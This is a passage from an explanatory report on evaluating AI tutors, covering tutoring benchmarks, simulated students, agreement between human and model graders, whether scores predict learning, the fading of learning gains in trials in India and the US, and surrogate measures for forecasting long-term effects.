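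GPT-4 scored almost perfectly at recognising mistakes on MRBench, but it withheld the answer in only 53% of its replies and made the next step clear in 46%. Srinivasa and colleagues' statement that it already scored almost perfectly on the benchmark therefore does not hold for every measure. Withholding the answer and making the next step clear depend partly on the model's instructions, so a developer can change both with a better prompt.

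TutorBench is not solved. In late November 2026, Muse Spark had the top score on Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard, with 68.6%. GPT-5.4 Pro came second with 56.6%, only a point ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from June 2025. The leaderboard doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so the top score may be out of date.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model then tested, scored 55.7%, and Scale Labs says that even it failed nearly half of the essential criteria. That overstates the problem, because the researchers kept a sample only if at least three of five leading models scored below 50% on it. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model gets 44% of ordinary tutoring wrong. Newer models don't always score higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro is generally more capable than 2.5 Pro but got 53.0%. Either its tutoring hasn't improved along with its other abilities or its replies cover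 fewer of the points on the rubric.

### Simulated students

A benchmark like MRBench evaluates only one reply. To test or train a tutor over a whole conversation, developers often use a simulated student, usually a language model told to play a learner. They can run it repeatedly without fatigue and test ten tutors on the same student in the same state, which is impossible with people.

Simulated students may cooperate too readily. In real chats, students often ignore the tutor's questions. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured how closely students followed the tutor's lead in 9,490 conversations, on a scale from −1 (the student sets her own agenda) to +1 (she follows the tutor). Averages in four benchmark datasets ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. Real students averaged 0.30 and 0.36 with two chatbots instructed to guide them, and about zero with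 two ordinary chatbots. A third guiding chatbot averaged 0.68, but its makers had selected examples of effective use.

Neagu and colleagues point out that ignoring the tutor isn't always bad. A student who has been stuck for hours may be right to want a direct answer. But a tutor that scores well with willing students may respond poorly to unwilling ones.

According to *StudentSim* (2026), which reviews earlier studies, simulated students also solve a different share of problems than real students and make different kinds of errors, and teachers find them too attentive, too fluent and emotionally flat. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) reports that researchers have hardly ever checked simulated students thoroughly against real ones. It proposes testing them by comparing what the simulated student says next in a dialogue with what the real student said.

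A simulated student may match real students' results for a different reason. Weitekamp and colleagues had two models work through exercises with feedback after each step, and compared their errors with those of 192 people. The models' error rates fell about as fast as the people's. But the models had seen far more maths in training than any student ever will, and the researchers suspect that the feedback mostly taught the models where on the screen to type each answer.

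A simulated student can play a fixed part, such as a student who goes silent after a wrong answer, so that the evaluator can record how the tutor responds, but it can't show how much a real student would learn from that response. A developer who trains a tutor until simulated students get the right answer is assuming that real students react to hints in the same way. *StudentSim* leaves that assumption to be tested in future experiments with real students.

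### How far graders agree

People agree most when the question is narrow. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had two people label how much help each of 300 replies gave, from none to a complete solution, and the two labels matched for 95% of the replies. On MRBench's criteria, the graders' average kappa was 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On TutorBench's pass/fail criteria, experts agreed 75% of the time, compared with the 50% that coin tosses would produce.

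Model graders have improved. In 2024, Maurya and colleagues used two small models to grade MRBench, and the models' grades mostly had a slight negative correlation with people's, except on human-likeness. A year later, TutorBench's judge agreed with experts 78% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. Specific criteria also help. In *MMTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark that uses images of maths problems, a model grader's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with experts' with a rubric and 0.56 without one. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between a model's overall ratings and those of eight people with tutoring experience.

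Human and model graders agree less on broad impressions. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) reports a blind comparison of tutors on four qualities. People and models preferred the same tutor, but the models' preferences were much stronger and their scores matched people's only weakly. Scores for the four qualities also tended to rise and fall together, so graders may have been scoring one general impression instead of four separate qualities.

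A grader's errors can also lean in one direction. In Lee and colleagues' 300 replies, the model grader labelled 57 complete solutions as explanations and only 9 explanations as complete solutions. Anyone using it to measure how often the tutor gave complete solutions would get too low a figure.

Graders might also favour replies that are warm or long. Abdulsalam and Aroyehun checked for this in human grades of 2,444 replies to maths mistakes. The models' replies were longer and more polite than those of expert tutors. Among replies to the same student message, politer ones got slightly lower grades, and length made no detectable difference. Those graders don't seem to have been swayed by style, but they were marking only four narrow criteria, such as whether the reply located the mistake.

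Other rubrics deliberately give credit for style. An encouraging tone is one of MRBench's eight criteria, and TutorBench gives points for tone and formatting. Most TutorBench criteria add points, so a longer reply also has more chances to earn them. Evaluators can measure this bias by adding a sentence of praise, or a paragraph that repeats the explanation, to replies they have already graded and then grading them again. Any rise in the score is bias, because neither addition teaches the student anything.

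### Training a tutor to raise its score

A score can work as a measurement but fail as a training target, which economists call Goodhart's law. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) gives an example. Each tutor planned a sequence of five activities for a student described in a short case. For each activity, the tutor made five choices, such as how much support to give, each with four options. The researchers scored each choice from −1 to +1 by how well it suited that student according to learning theory, then averaged the scores.

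They first used this score on plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro for 2,000 invented students. They then trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to make the highest-scoring choices and had it rewrite the plans for the 30 cases with the lowest scores. The average score on those cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42. Thirty-one people with education degrees rated the old and new plans without knowing which were which, and their average rating fell from 4.46 out of 5 for the old plans to 3.03 for the new ones. Ratings of eight plans that hadn't changed stayed about the same.

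The problem came from the scoring rule, which treated each activity separately and assumed that the student stayed the same throughout. The best-scoring plan therefore repeated the best single activity five times, and the trained model produced that plan for every student. It also gave 200 new students the same kind of task, repeated practice, whatever they already knew. Real students change as they learn, and a good teacher reduces the support or moves on to something harder.

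Repetition may not explain the whole fall in ratings, because the trained model also wrote shorter, generic descriptions that hardly mentioned the student, and the raters may have disliked those just as much. The ratings are opinions, so the experiment doesn't show that students would have learned less, but it does show that a developer who watched only the score would have believed the tutor was improving.

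Most rubric benchmarks grade one reply at a time, so they would also miss problems that appear only over several replies. A tutor trained on MRBench's criteria could ask a good guiding question after every mistake and keep asking questions after the student had understood, as LearnLM sometimes did in the British trial.

### Do the scores predict learning?

Lee and colleagues tested whether a score for tutor behaviour helps predict exam results. Their data came from an introductory AI course at an American university, where 203 students used a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini for programming assignments. The chatbot had no instructions about teaching. The researchers placed 14,637 of its replies on a five-level scale, from no real help, through prompting, hinting and explaining, to a complete solution. They call this the scaffolding level, although a higher level means more direct help.

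The students took three exams without the chatbot. Lee and colleagues first predicted each student's exam score from earlier results and the kinds of messages the student had sent. These accounted for 12% to 30% of the differences between students' scores. Adding the average level of help accounted for another 1 to 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant for any exam. More direct help went with slightly higher scores on the first two exams and slightly lower scores on the third.

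This is weak evidence that the amount of help doesn't matter. About 55% of the replies were complete solutions and 40% were explanations, and only 43 in the whole dataset were hints. When nearly all students get similar help, it can't explain much of the difference between their exam scores. Students also chose what to ask for, and an average level of help doesn't distinguish solutions that served as worked examples from ones that replaced practice. The study does show that a score can be reliable, meaning that people agree on it, and still barely predict who will do well.

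*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of conversational AI tutors and sorted them by the strongest evidence each offered about learners.

| Strongest evidence in the study | Number of studies |
| --- | --- |
| A component works, or replies have some basic quality | 12 |
| Replies show good teaching, according to people or a model | 49 |
| Students do something different afterwards, such as completing a task | 17 |
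| Students learn more | 9 |
| Students can still do it later, or can do something new | 1 |

The lack of a learning measure in 78 of these studies is not necessarily a flaw, because many never set out to show that students learn. But developers deciding which kind of reply to aim for are relying mostly on the evidence in the second row. The evidence in the third row is closer to a measure of learning. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), for example, examines 10,000 pieces of student programming work to see whether students acted on an AI tutor's feedback. However, a student can make a suggested change without understanding it, and the study leaves the link with test scores to later work.

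Two of the trials with real students allow a rough check of whether scores for tutor replies predict learning. In the Turkish classrooms, a rubric that marks tutors down for giving the answer would have ranked GPT Tutor above GPT Base, and GPT Tutor's users scored higher on the exam. In the fence experiment, a grader would probably have preferred the personalised explanations to the bare answer, but participants scored no better with them.

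No one seems to have tested a rubric benchmark by comparing its ranking of tutors with a ranking by how much their students learned. *StudentBench* (2026) provides the second of these rankings. Its researchers gave 2,383 people a practice test for the GRE, the American exam for entry to graduate school, then a session with a human tutor, an AI tutor or no tutor, then a second test. They tested 13 AI tutors for each section of the exam. On average, people gained about as much from AI tutors as from human ones. In maths, average gains were larger with several of the AI tutors than with the human tutors, while human tutors did best in the verbal section. The second test followed the tutoring, so the ranking may not hold for what people remember later.

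### What a benchmark is good for

A benchmark can still identify a bad tutor before any student uses it. Nobody needs a trial to know that a tutor shouldn't accept 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 or misstate a rule. Developers can run the same few hundred dialogues on every new version overnight and see whether either fault has become more common. EduFrameTrap is a benchmark that checks whether tutors give way under pressure.

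Good formatting and a kind tone can make up for incorrect maths in an average score, so developers should set a separate limit for each fault. They should also keep some test dialogues out of training and replace them from time to time, because a model trained on the test dialogues can pass without being a better tutor.

If two versions of a tutor both pass, one with 80% and the other with 70%, the developer knows that the first meets more of the criteria. Whether its students learn more depends on whether the criteria are the right ones, and the developer can find that out only by measuring students' learning.

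### Checking a benchmark against a trial

To validate a benchmark, researchers would score several AI tutors and publish the scores. They would then randomly assign students in the same schools to the tutors and give all the students the same unaided test some time after the teaching. If the benchmark is valid, students of higher-scoring tutors should learn more. Publishing the scores first prevents anyone from adjusting the criteria until the rankings match the learning results.

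The number of tutors matters as much as the number of students. With two tutors, an uninformative benchmark has an even chance of picking the better one, and with three it will get the whole order right one time in six. If a trial of ten tutors finds a correlation of 0.6 between benchmark score and learning, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. With 30 tutors, the same result would narrow the range to roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Adding students to the ten-tutor trial can't narrow it much, because each tutor still supplies only one data point.

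The trial needs enough students to measure each tutor's effect. Suppose the tutors' true effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 SD, which would be a fairly wide spread for programs of the same kind. With 100 students per tutor, the chance error in each tutor's average is also about 0.1 SD, so even a perfect benchmark would correlate at only about 0.7 with the measured effects. With 1,000 students per tutor, the correlation would be about 0.95, but a trial of ten tutors would need 10,000 students. Adjusting for earlier test scores would considerably reduce the number of students needed.

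Researchers could already run the tutors from *StudentBench* through MRBench or TutorBench as a first check. Because *StudentBench*'s pooled results cover only 12 tutors, their correlation with the benchmark scores would have to be nearly 0.6 to be statistically significant. A useful benchmark might easily fall short of that, since there were fewer than 200 people per tutor on average.

Researchers can easily create more tutors by giving one model different instructions, such as to hint or to explain, or to step in after every error or only when asked. If they include a deliberately bad tutor, they should also report the correlation between scores and learning without it. A single tutor that scores terribly and teaches nothing can produce a high correlation on its own, even if the benchmark doesn't distinguish between the others.

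They should also compare the benchmark with a plain maths test. More capable models may write better tutoring replies and also make fewer maths errors, in which case the maths test might predict students' learning just as well as a rubric with 15,000 criteria. Running it on the same tutors would take little work.

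## What remains weeks and years later

The date of a test can decide which tutor looks better. The gap between students with a tutor and students without one keeps changing after the teaching stops:

later gap = gap at the end of the teaching − extra forgetting by the tutored students − extra learning since then by the comparison students

Suppose a class that practised fractions with a tutor scores 60% on an unaided test in March, and a class that practised without one scores 50%. Both classes review fractions with their teachers in April, which adds 4 points to the tutored class's score and 9 to the other's, because the other class had more left to learn. By June, forgetting has lowered the tutored class's score by 8 points and the other's by 5. The tutored class now scores 56% and the other class 54%, so the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 2.

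Researchers call this shrinkage fade-out. The June gap alone doesn't show how much of the fade-out came from forgetting and how much from the other class catching up. Students who forget need more practice after the programme. If the comparison class caught up instead, the tutored students had a head start of some months, and its value depends on whether their teachers used it to move on to something harder. Researchers can separate the two by reporting each group's scores over time on one scale, as well as the gap.

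A test given right after teaching overstates the benefit of methods that leave answers fresh in students' minds, as rereading did in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment. It understates the benefit of methods that slow practice down by making students work out the answer or by spreading the work over several days. A tutor that sets twelve fraction equations in one evening will often look at least as good on a test right after practice as one that spreads them over three evenings, but the first tutor's students will probably remember less a month later.

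### A physics lesson at Harvard

Probably the best-known gain from an AI tutor was measured right after the lessons. The Harvard physicist Gregory Kestin and his colleagues taught lessons in a physics course either in class or through an AI tutor called PS2 Pal, and gave students a short test at the start and end of each lesson. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) gives average scores of 4.4 after the AI lessons and 3.6 after the classes, a large difference for a single lesson.

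The classes were also a demanding comparison. According to the public broadcaster KQED, Kestin's students first work on problems with classmates while he gives feedback, and he explains directly only after they have struggled for a while. PS2 Pal took students through the same activities, used the feedback notes he had prepared for class, and encouraged them to try a problem before it revealed the answer.

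Tests at the end of a lesson don't measure whether PS2 Pal users kept their lead over students taught in class until the final exam. The lead might have disappeared, since struggling with a problem in class tends to help students later. But PS2 Pal also made students try first, so the lead may have lasted. A course can find out with little effort by randomly assigning each student some topics to learn with the tutor and others to learn in class, then comparing final exam results on the two sets of topics.

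### Vadodara, a year later

Researchers have followed students for longer after some older programmes, including remedial teaching in the Indian cities of Vadodara and Mumbai. *Remedying Education* (Banerjee, Cole and colleagues, 2007) describes two programmes run by the Indian charity Pratham. In the first, young women from the neighbourhood taught grade 1 and 2 reading and arithmetic to struggling children in grades 3 and 4. The women had finished secondary school and had two weeks' training, and they took groups of 15 to 20 children out of class for two hours a day. The second, in Vadodara only, gave grade 4 children two hours a week of computer games with maths problems that matched their level, with two children sharing each computer.

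Remedial teaching raised the average score in the grades that received it by 0.14 SD in the first year and 0.28 SD in the second. The children the tutors taught gained about 0.6 SD in the second year, while their classmates showed no detectable gain. The games raised maths scores by 0.35 SD in their first year and 0.47 SD in their second.

In Vadodara, the researchers tested the children again a year after the programme ended. About 20% missed this test, with similar proportions in the programme and comparison groups.

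| Programme and children | What the test covered | At the end | A year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remedial teaching, all children | Maths and language | 0.33 SD | 0.04 SD |
| Remedial teaching, weakest third | Maths and language | 0.43 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Maths games, all children | Maths | 0.35 SD | 0.09 SD |
| Maths games, weakest third | Maths | 0.43 SD | 0.11 SD |

A year later, about a quarter of the gain from the games remained. About an eighth of the average gain from remedial teaching remained, which could easily have been chance, but the gain for the weakest third, the children most likely to have worked with a tutor, was still statistically significant. In maths alone, remedial teaching was slightly ahead of the games at the end of the programmes (0.37 SD against 0.35 SD) but behind a year later (0.05 SD against 0.09 SD). These differences between the programmes are well within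 chance, but their ranking on the first test would not have been a reliable guide to their ranking on the second.

Banerjee and colleagues offer several explanations. The 0.10 SD may be what children really learned, and the rest may have been knowledge they soon forgot, better test-taking, or extra effort from children who were grateful for the attention. Children may also have kept what they learned, but other influences outweighed it as they grew older. Or gains may last only if teaching keeps reinforcing them. In Mumbai, two years of remedial teaching raised maths scores by 0.61 SD, a larger gain than one year produced. The second year did not add to the gain in Vadodara, but riots there had disrupted schools in the first year, and scores fell in both groups afterwards.

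Even a small lasting gain may be worthwhile, since remedial teaching cost about $2.25 per student per year and the games about $15. But the researchers point out that a gain that kept fading at this rate would soon disappear, and one follow-up can't show whether it did.

### Cognitive Tutor's second year

A programme can also become more effective over time as schools learn how to use it. The research organisation RAND ran a trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I in 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven American states. The programme combined a textbook with the Cognitive Tutor software, whose staged hints students had learned to click through. Schools were supposed to spend two days a week on the software and three on teacher-led lessons. A lottery within groups of similar schools decided which used the programme and which kept their usual algebra course. Each school took part for two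 years, with new students in the second.

*Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary from the US Department of Education's research arm (IES), reports no significant difference in the first year between students with the programme and those without it. In the second year, high school students with the programme scored about 0.2 SD higher. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant, possibly because fewer students took part.

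Even the high school result is less certain than the summary suggests. What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), a review of the high school trial, lists neither year's result as significant. But the programme seems to have improved. *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems* (Sales, Prihar and colleagues) analysed answers to each test question and found a significant difference between the two years' effects in high schools. In the first year, students with the programme did worse on several questions about rearranging algebraic expressions. In the second, they no longer did worse on those questions, and they did better on some questions about graphs.

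The second year's students were new, so they had not built up a gain over two years. The difference between the years must come from a change in the schools or from chance. A one-year trial would have found that the programme didn't work, and few trials of AI tutors have run for even one year. Khanmigo's effect in Tennessee was also larger in the second year than in the first.

### When students used it less and learned more

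Over time, students spent less time on the software and followed its rules less closely, the opposite of what one might expect if teachers had become better at using the programme. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) examined the software's logs for 4,460 students in 18 of the high schools that used it. The software divides algebra into short sections and is meant to keep a student in each one until she has mastered its skills, but she can also leave a section because she runs out of problems or her teacher moves her on.

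| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median hours on the software | 33.5 | 23.8 |
| Median problems worked | 309 | 228 |
| Sections that ended in mastery | 85% | 81% |
| Sections a teacher cut short | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Effect on high school algebra scores | None detectable | About 0.2 SD |

A school official who judged the programme by these logs would have concluded that it was getting worse. One explanation is that schools had learned to fit the software to their needs. In the second year, many schools in Texas, Michigan and Kentucky asked for custom versions of the course that reordered topics and left some out. More students reached the unit on equations with the unknown on both sides, even though students did fewer problems overall. Another explanation is that much of the gain came from the textbook and the three weekly lessons, which the logs don't record. With only two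 years to compare, it could also be a coincidence that the logs and the gain moved in opposite directions.

Skipping mastery may still harm individual students. Israni and colleagues compared classmates with similar earlier scores and backgrounds. Those whom a teacher had moved on before mastery at least once scored about 0.15 SD lower at the end of the year. These moves weren't randomized, and teachers often moved students who had fallen behind their class, so the students may have been struggling in ways that earlier scores didn't capture. An unmeasured difference as influential as those scores could account for nearly all of the gap. The estimate also varied between classrooms and was positive in some.

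Both findings can be true. Teachers cut short only about one section in fifty, too few to have much effect on a school's average, however bad it was for the students concerned.

Hours of use and mastery rates are therefore poor measures of how well a school is using a program. They are useful for finding students who hardly use it, as in the American reading trials. Hours also correlated with learning in Rajasthan, where schools kept using Mindspark in the same way. But when teachers change what students do with a program, hours of use are no longer comparable from one year to the next. A developer that rewarded schools for high mastery rates might discourage useful changes, such as skipping a topic students already know.

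### ASSISTments after a year

The most encouraging evidence that gains from software can last comes from ASSISTments, a free American website for maths homework. Students solve problems on paper, type in their answers, find out at once whether they are right and can ask for hints. Their teacher gets a report of each student's answers and the most common mistakes. Some problem sets have a mastery rule like NUMI's. The site also retests students at regular intervals on skills they had mastered, and this spaced practice should slow forgetting.

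In an earlier trial in Maine, grade 7 students in schools with ASSISTments scored 0.18 SD higher at the end of the year, according to Sales and colleagues. A larger trial in North Carolina randomly assigned 63 schools, 32 of which used the site. *Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among 5,991 students who were in grade 7 in 2019–20, those from the ASSISTments schools scored 0.10 SD higher on the state test at the end of grade 8. According to Overdeck Family Foundation's *Long-Term Effects of an Online Math Tool on U.S. Adolescents’ Achievement*, 21.5% of the students from ASSISTments schools reached the proficient level, compared with 15.8% of the others.

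The researchers preregistered the grade 8 test as their main outcome, according to *A Replication Randomized Controlled Trial (RCT) of ASSISTments*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, a charity that helped fund the trial. The summary puts the gain at about 31% of what eighth graders normally learn in a year, which implies a normal yearly gain of roughly 0.32 SD.

The pandemic makes it hard to say how much of the original gain this represents. Schools closed in March 2020, the state cancelled that spring's test, and only 43% of the teachers with ASSISTments kept using it remotely. What Works Clearinghouse's *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning* (2025) lists no significant difference between the groups on another maths test from the end of the programme. The gain may have emerged only in grade 8, or the first test may have failed to detect it because of that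 spring's disruption.

Some of the later gain may also come from continued use of ASSISTments. The researchers gave no help to grade 8 teachers, but the site is free and any teacher could have used it. Most of the state's schools taught remotely for much of that year, when students who already knew how to use ASSISTments would have had an advantage.

The gain in Maine does not seem to come only from familiarity with the kind of questions on the site. If it did, students should have gained most on the test questions closest to their ASSISTments work. Sales and colleagues found no evidence of this pattern, although they matched questions to topics only roughly.

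### Which gains last

Fade-out is common well beyond software. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout*, by Watts, Hart and Bailey, combined 87 randomised trials that followed children after a programme ended. The programmes taught skills ranging from reading and maths to social skills, and the effects of most of them faded. The amount of fading varied, but the programmes' main features explained little of the variation. So a developer can't assume that a gain will last because the tutor has a feature that ought to make it last, such as giving hints instead of answers.

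Hart, Bailey and colleagues found in *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* that larger gains also tend to fade more. Some of this would happen even if nobody forgot anything. A very large first result is more likely to be partly due to chance, or to a test that closely matched the lessons, and neither advantage carries over to a later test. A large immediate gain like the one at Harvard is therefore likely to shrink more than a modest one.

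*On the Mechanisms of Intervention Effect Fade-Out* (Dietrichson, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a review of programmes for students at risk of falling behind, adds another possible cause, which is that a programme can change how much time and money parents and schools later put into a student. For example, a school may stop giving a student remedial lessons once her scores rise, while similar students in the comparison group continue to get them. The gap would then shrink because the comparison students got more help.

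Some effects persist, though. *ASSISTments* (2024), a page from Social Programs That Work, which rates social programmes, also lists Saga, which provides maths tutoring by human tutors. Saga's gains in maths lasted until the end of grade 11.

Some effects seem to fade and then return. Hart (2025), in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, reports that programmes whose effects on children's skills faded have sometimes improved the same people's lives as adults. In her doctoral thesis, Hart found that lasting gains in social and emotional skills were unlikely to explain this, because gains in those skills faded too. She found some support for another idea, that a gain in one skill spreads to others. For example, a child who reads a little better may follow science lessons a little better and enjoy school slightly more. Each gain might be too small for a test to detect, but together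 they could matter twenty years later.

The idea that a programme can have benefits in adulthood even after its test-score gains fade could be used to excuse any tutor whose effects disappear. The programmes with such benefits generally did something substantial for children, and there's no reason yet to think that a week with a chatbot would have similar effects. Faded gains are a reason to measure later outcomes, such as course grades or whether students stay in school, but they aren't evidence that those outcomes will be good.

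A disappointing follow-up may also have too few students to detect the remaining effect. If an effect of 0.20 SD fades as much as the gain from the games in Vadodara, about 0.05 SD remains. An observed effect of 0.20 SD is statistically significant with about 400 students, but one of 0.05 SD needs more than 6,000. A trial of 400 students that finds nothing a year later can therefore rule out a large lasting effect but not a typical one.

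### How long trials of AI tutors have waited

Two university trials of AI teaching tested students after a longer delay than most others did. *AI-assisted case-based learning and flipped classroom to improve clinical decision-making* describes a course in reproductive medicine in which students interviewed simulated patients on a computer, ordered tests and made diagnoses. Two weeks after the course they averaged 81.4 points on an exam, compared with 76.2 for students who had heard the same cases in lectures.

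*Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Teacher-Supervised AI-Assisted Closed-Loop Learning Model* describes an eight-week laboratory course in animal physiology at Foshan University in China. The 196 students in the groups with AI averaged 94.3 on the final exam, compared with 89.1 for the 190 without it. The researchers also looked at grades in a later course that builds on this one.

The table lists these two with the main trials of AI tutors, ordered by the time between the AI teaching and the last test.

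| Trial | When students took the last test | Result on that test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Khanmigo in Tennessee | End of each school year, with the programme still running | Gain of 0.06 SD a year |
| PS2 Pal at Harvard | End of the lesson | 4.4 against 3.6 in class |
| GPT Tutor in Turkey | End of the same session | No gain over a textbook |
| Socratic tutor for fence problems | Straight after practice | 0.24 SD above written explanations |
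| LearnLM on Eedi | Start of the next topic | 66% right against 56% with a written hint |
| Chatbot for reading in England | 3 days later | About 0.4 SD below taking notes |
| NUMI in Tennessee | About a week later | No overall gain |
| ChatGPT for essay research | A week later | Gain of 0.21 SD, just short of significance |
| Simulated patients in medicine | 2 weeks later | 81.4 against 76.2 |
| AI-assisted physiology course | In a later course | No significant difference |

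The longest gap in the table between AI teaching and a test of the same material is two weeks, whereas the children in Vadodara and the students in North Carolina took their last tests a year after their programmes ended.

The grades from the later physiology course came after a longer gap, but they measure how well students learned something new. Students from the AI groups averaged 85.9 in that course and the others 84.3. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 3.5 points, so the early advantage may have vanished or partly carried over. The two-week result in medicine is clearer but harder to credit to the AI, because one group practised on patients while the other listened to lectures. Students who had practised on actors playing the same patients might have done just as well.

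## Using later outcomes in an evaluation

Developers replace the model behind an AI tutor faster than researchers can follow its students. Google changed the model even during a nine-week trial in Sierra Leone. According to Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. Google announced the results in June 2026, six months after the trial ended. If the trial had lasted a school year and tested the students again a year later, its results would have been about a tutor several versions old.

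A developer deciding this month whether to release a new version can't wait for later outcomes. She has to judge it by a surrogate, an early measurement used in their place.

### Forecasting a later outcome from an early one

Medical researchers have the same problem. A cancer trial may take years to show whether a drug prolongs life, so researchers often measure tumour size instead. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition under which this works: among patients with the same tumour size and background, knowing who got the drug must not help predict how long they will live. For a tutor, the condition is that students with the same quiz score and background do equally well on average at the end of the year, whether or not they had the tutor.

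Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, turn this condition into a method for forecasting effects. Call the early measurement S, the student's background X (earlier test scores, for example) and the later outcome Y. Researchers first take past data on students for whom they know all three, and estimate the average later outcome for each combination of early measurement and background:

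h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

In the new trial they measure S and X for every student and use h to predict each student's later outcome. The forecast effect is the difference between the groups' average predictions:

forecast effect = average h in the tutor group − average h in the comparison group

The forecast is right on average if three assumptions hold. The two groups must be alike before the teaching starts, which a lottery ensures. The tutor's whole effect on the later outcome must show up in the early measurement, which is Prentice's condition. And students in the trial must have the same expected later outcome as past students with the same early measurement and background. Athey and colleagues call this last assumption comparability and point out that researchers rarely state it.

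The data can't show whether the last two assumptions hold, because the trial doesn't yet have the later outcome and the past data include nobody who used the new tutor. Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on a finished trial. In the late 1980s, a Californian job-training programme randomly assigned people on welfare to take part or not, and researchers recorded their employment for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over those nine years. Athey and colleagues set that result aside and tried to forecast it from the first few quarters, using people in three other parts of California as the past data.

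Over the first six quarters, employment in Riverside was 11.7 points higher with the programme, nearly double the long-run effect, because the gain later faded. The surrogate index based on those six quarters forecast a long-run effect of 6.1 points, close to the actual effect. The index based on only the first quarter forecast 1.1 points. The method can therefore allow for fade-out, but only if the early measurements contain enough information about later outcomes.

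### A forecast with the wrong sign

An invented example shows how the method can fail with an AI tutor. A school has years of records from practice software without AI. In these records, a student's year-end score, out of 100, is on average 20 plus 0.6 times the percentage of practice questions she got right. The school then gives an AI tutor to a randomly chosen half of its students. The two halves have similar earlier scores, so the example can leave X out.

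| | Comparison group | Tutor group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practice questions right | 60% | 80% | +20 |
| Year-end score forecast from practice | 56 | 68 | +12 |
| Quiz questions right three weeks later, without the tutor | 50% | 45% | −5 |
| Year-end score forecast from the quiz | 56 | 53 | −3 |
| Actual year-end score | 56 | 53 | −3 |

Practice scores predict a gain of 12 points, but the students lose 3. In the old records, a student who got 80% right had worked out most of the answers herself. In the tutor group, the tutor supplied many of them. Two students with the same practice score can therefore have different prospects depending on whether they had the tutor, so Prentice's condition fails. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the early measure but worsens the later outcome.

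The quiz forecast comes from a second pattern in the old records, in which the year-end score is on average 26 plus 0.6 times the quiz percentage. The forecast has the right sign because nobody helped the students with the quiz. It is exactly right only because the example assumes that the tutor affects the year-end score solely through what students know three weeks later. If the tutor had drilled students on the kinds of question in the quiz, the quiz forecast would have shown a gain too. Athey and colleagues suggest using several different tests together to reduce this problem of "teaching to the test".

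Even a quiz that measures learning accurately can lead to too large a forecast. Quiz scores predict year-end scores partly because some students are keener or have more help at home, and do well on both. Raising a student's quiz score by 5 points doesn't give her those advantages, so her year-end score may rise by less than 3 points. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), forecasts that ignore such hidden differences overestimate long-term effects. Adjusting for earlier scores removes some of the error but probably not all of it.

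### Which early measures to trust

Online companies have far more experience with surrogates than schools do, because they run thousands of short experiments and care about results months later. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix. Forecasts from the first 14 days led to the same statistical conclusion as the 63-day results about 95% of the time, but they identified only 65% of the changes that the 63-day results showed to be worth launching.

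*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from online platforms and universities agreed that it is rare for a change to help at first and do harm later, or the reverse. The exceptions included changes to the quality of what people see. When Facebook switched off some quality controls, mainly those against clickbait, for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month and less active after two years. A tutor that gives answers may be a similar case, since students get something they want now and are worse off later.

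The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an earlier measurement of the same outcome, which is the kind Netflix used. For a school that cares about an unaided test at the end of the year, this means an unaided test a few weeks in. The trials in the earlier sections support the same choice. The table ranks seven candidate surrogates, weakest first.

| Early measure | What the trials found |
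| --- | --- |
| Student ratings | English pupils preferred the chatbot that left them with the lowest scores |
| Practice accuracy | Plain GPT-4 raised it by 48% in Turkey, and exam scores fell by 17% |
| Mastery reached | NUMI's rule nearly doubled the share of students who got three in a row, with no gain a week later |
| Platform time | It tracked gains in Rajasthan, but fell while Cognitive Tutor's results improved |
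| Errors the student resolves | It favoured the better kind of help on Eedi, but greatly exaggerated the difference |
| Immediate unaided test | It detected the harm in Turkey, but it can favour methods whose benefits soon fade |
| Delayed unaided test | It is closest to the goal, though most of the gains in Vadodara disappeared within a year |

This order is a judgement based on a few trials for each measure. No trial has compared all seven with a later outcome for the same set of tutors, and neighbouring rows could be in the wrong order. The division between the two unaided tests and the other five measures is more certain, because a tutor or a rule can raise any of those five without the student learning more.

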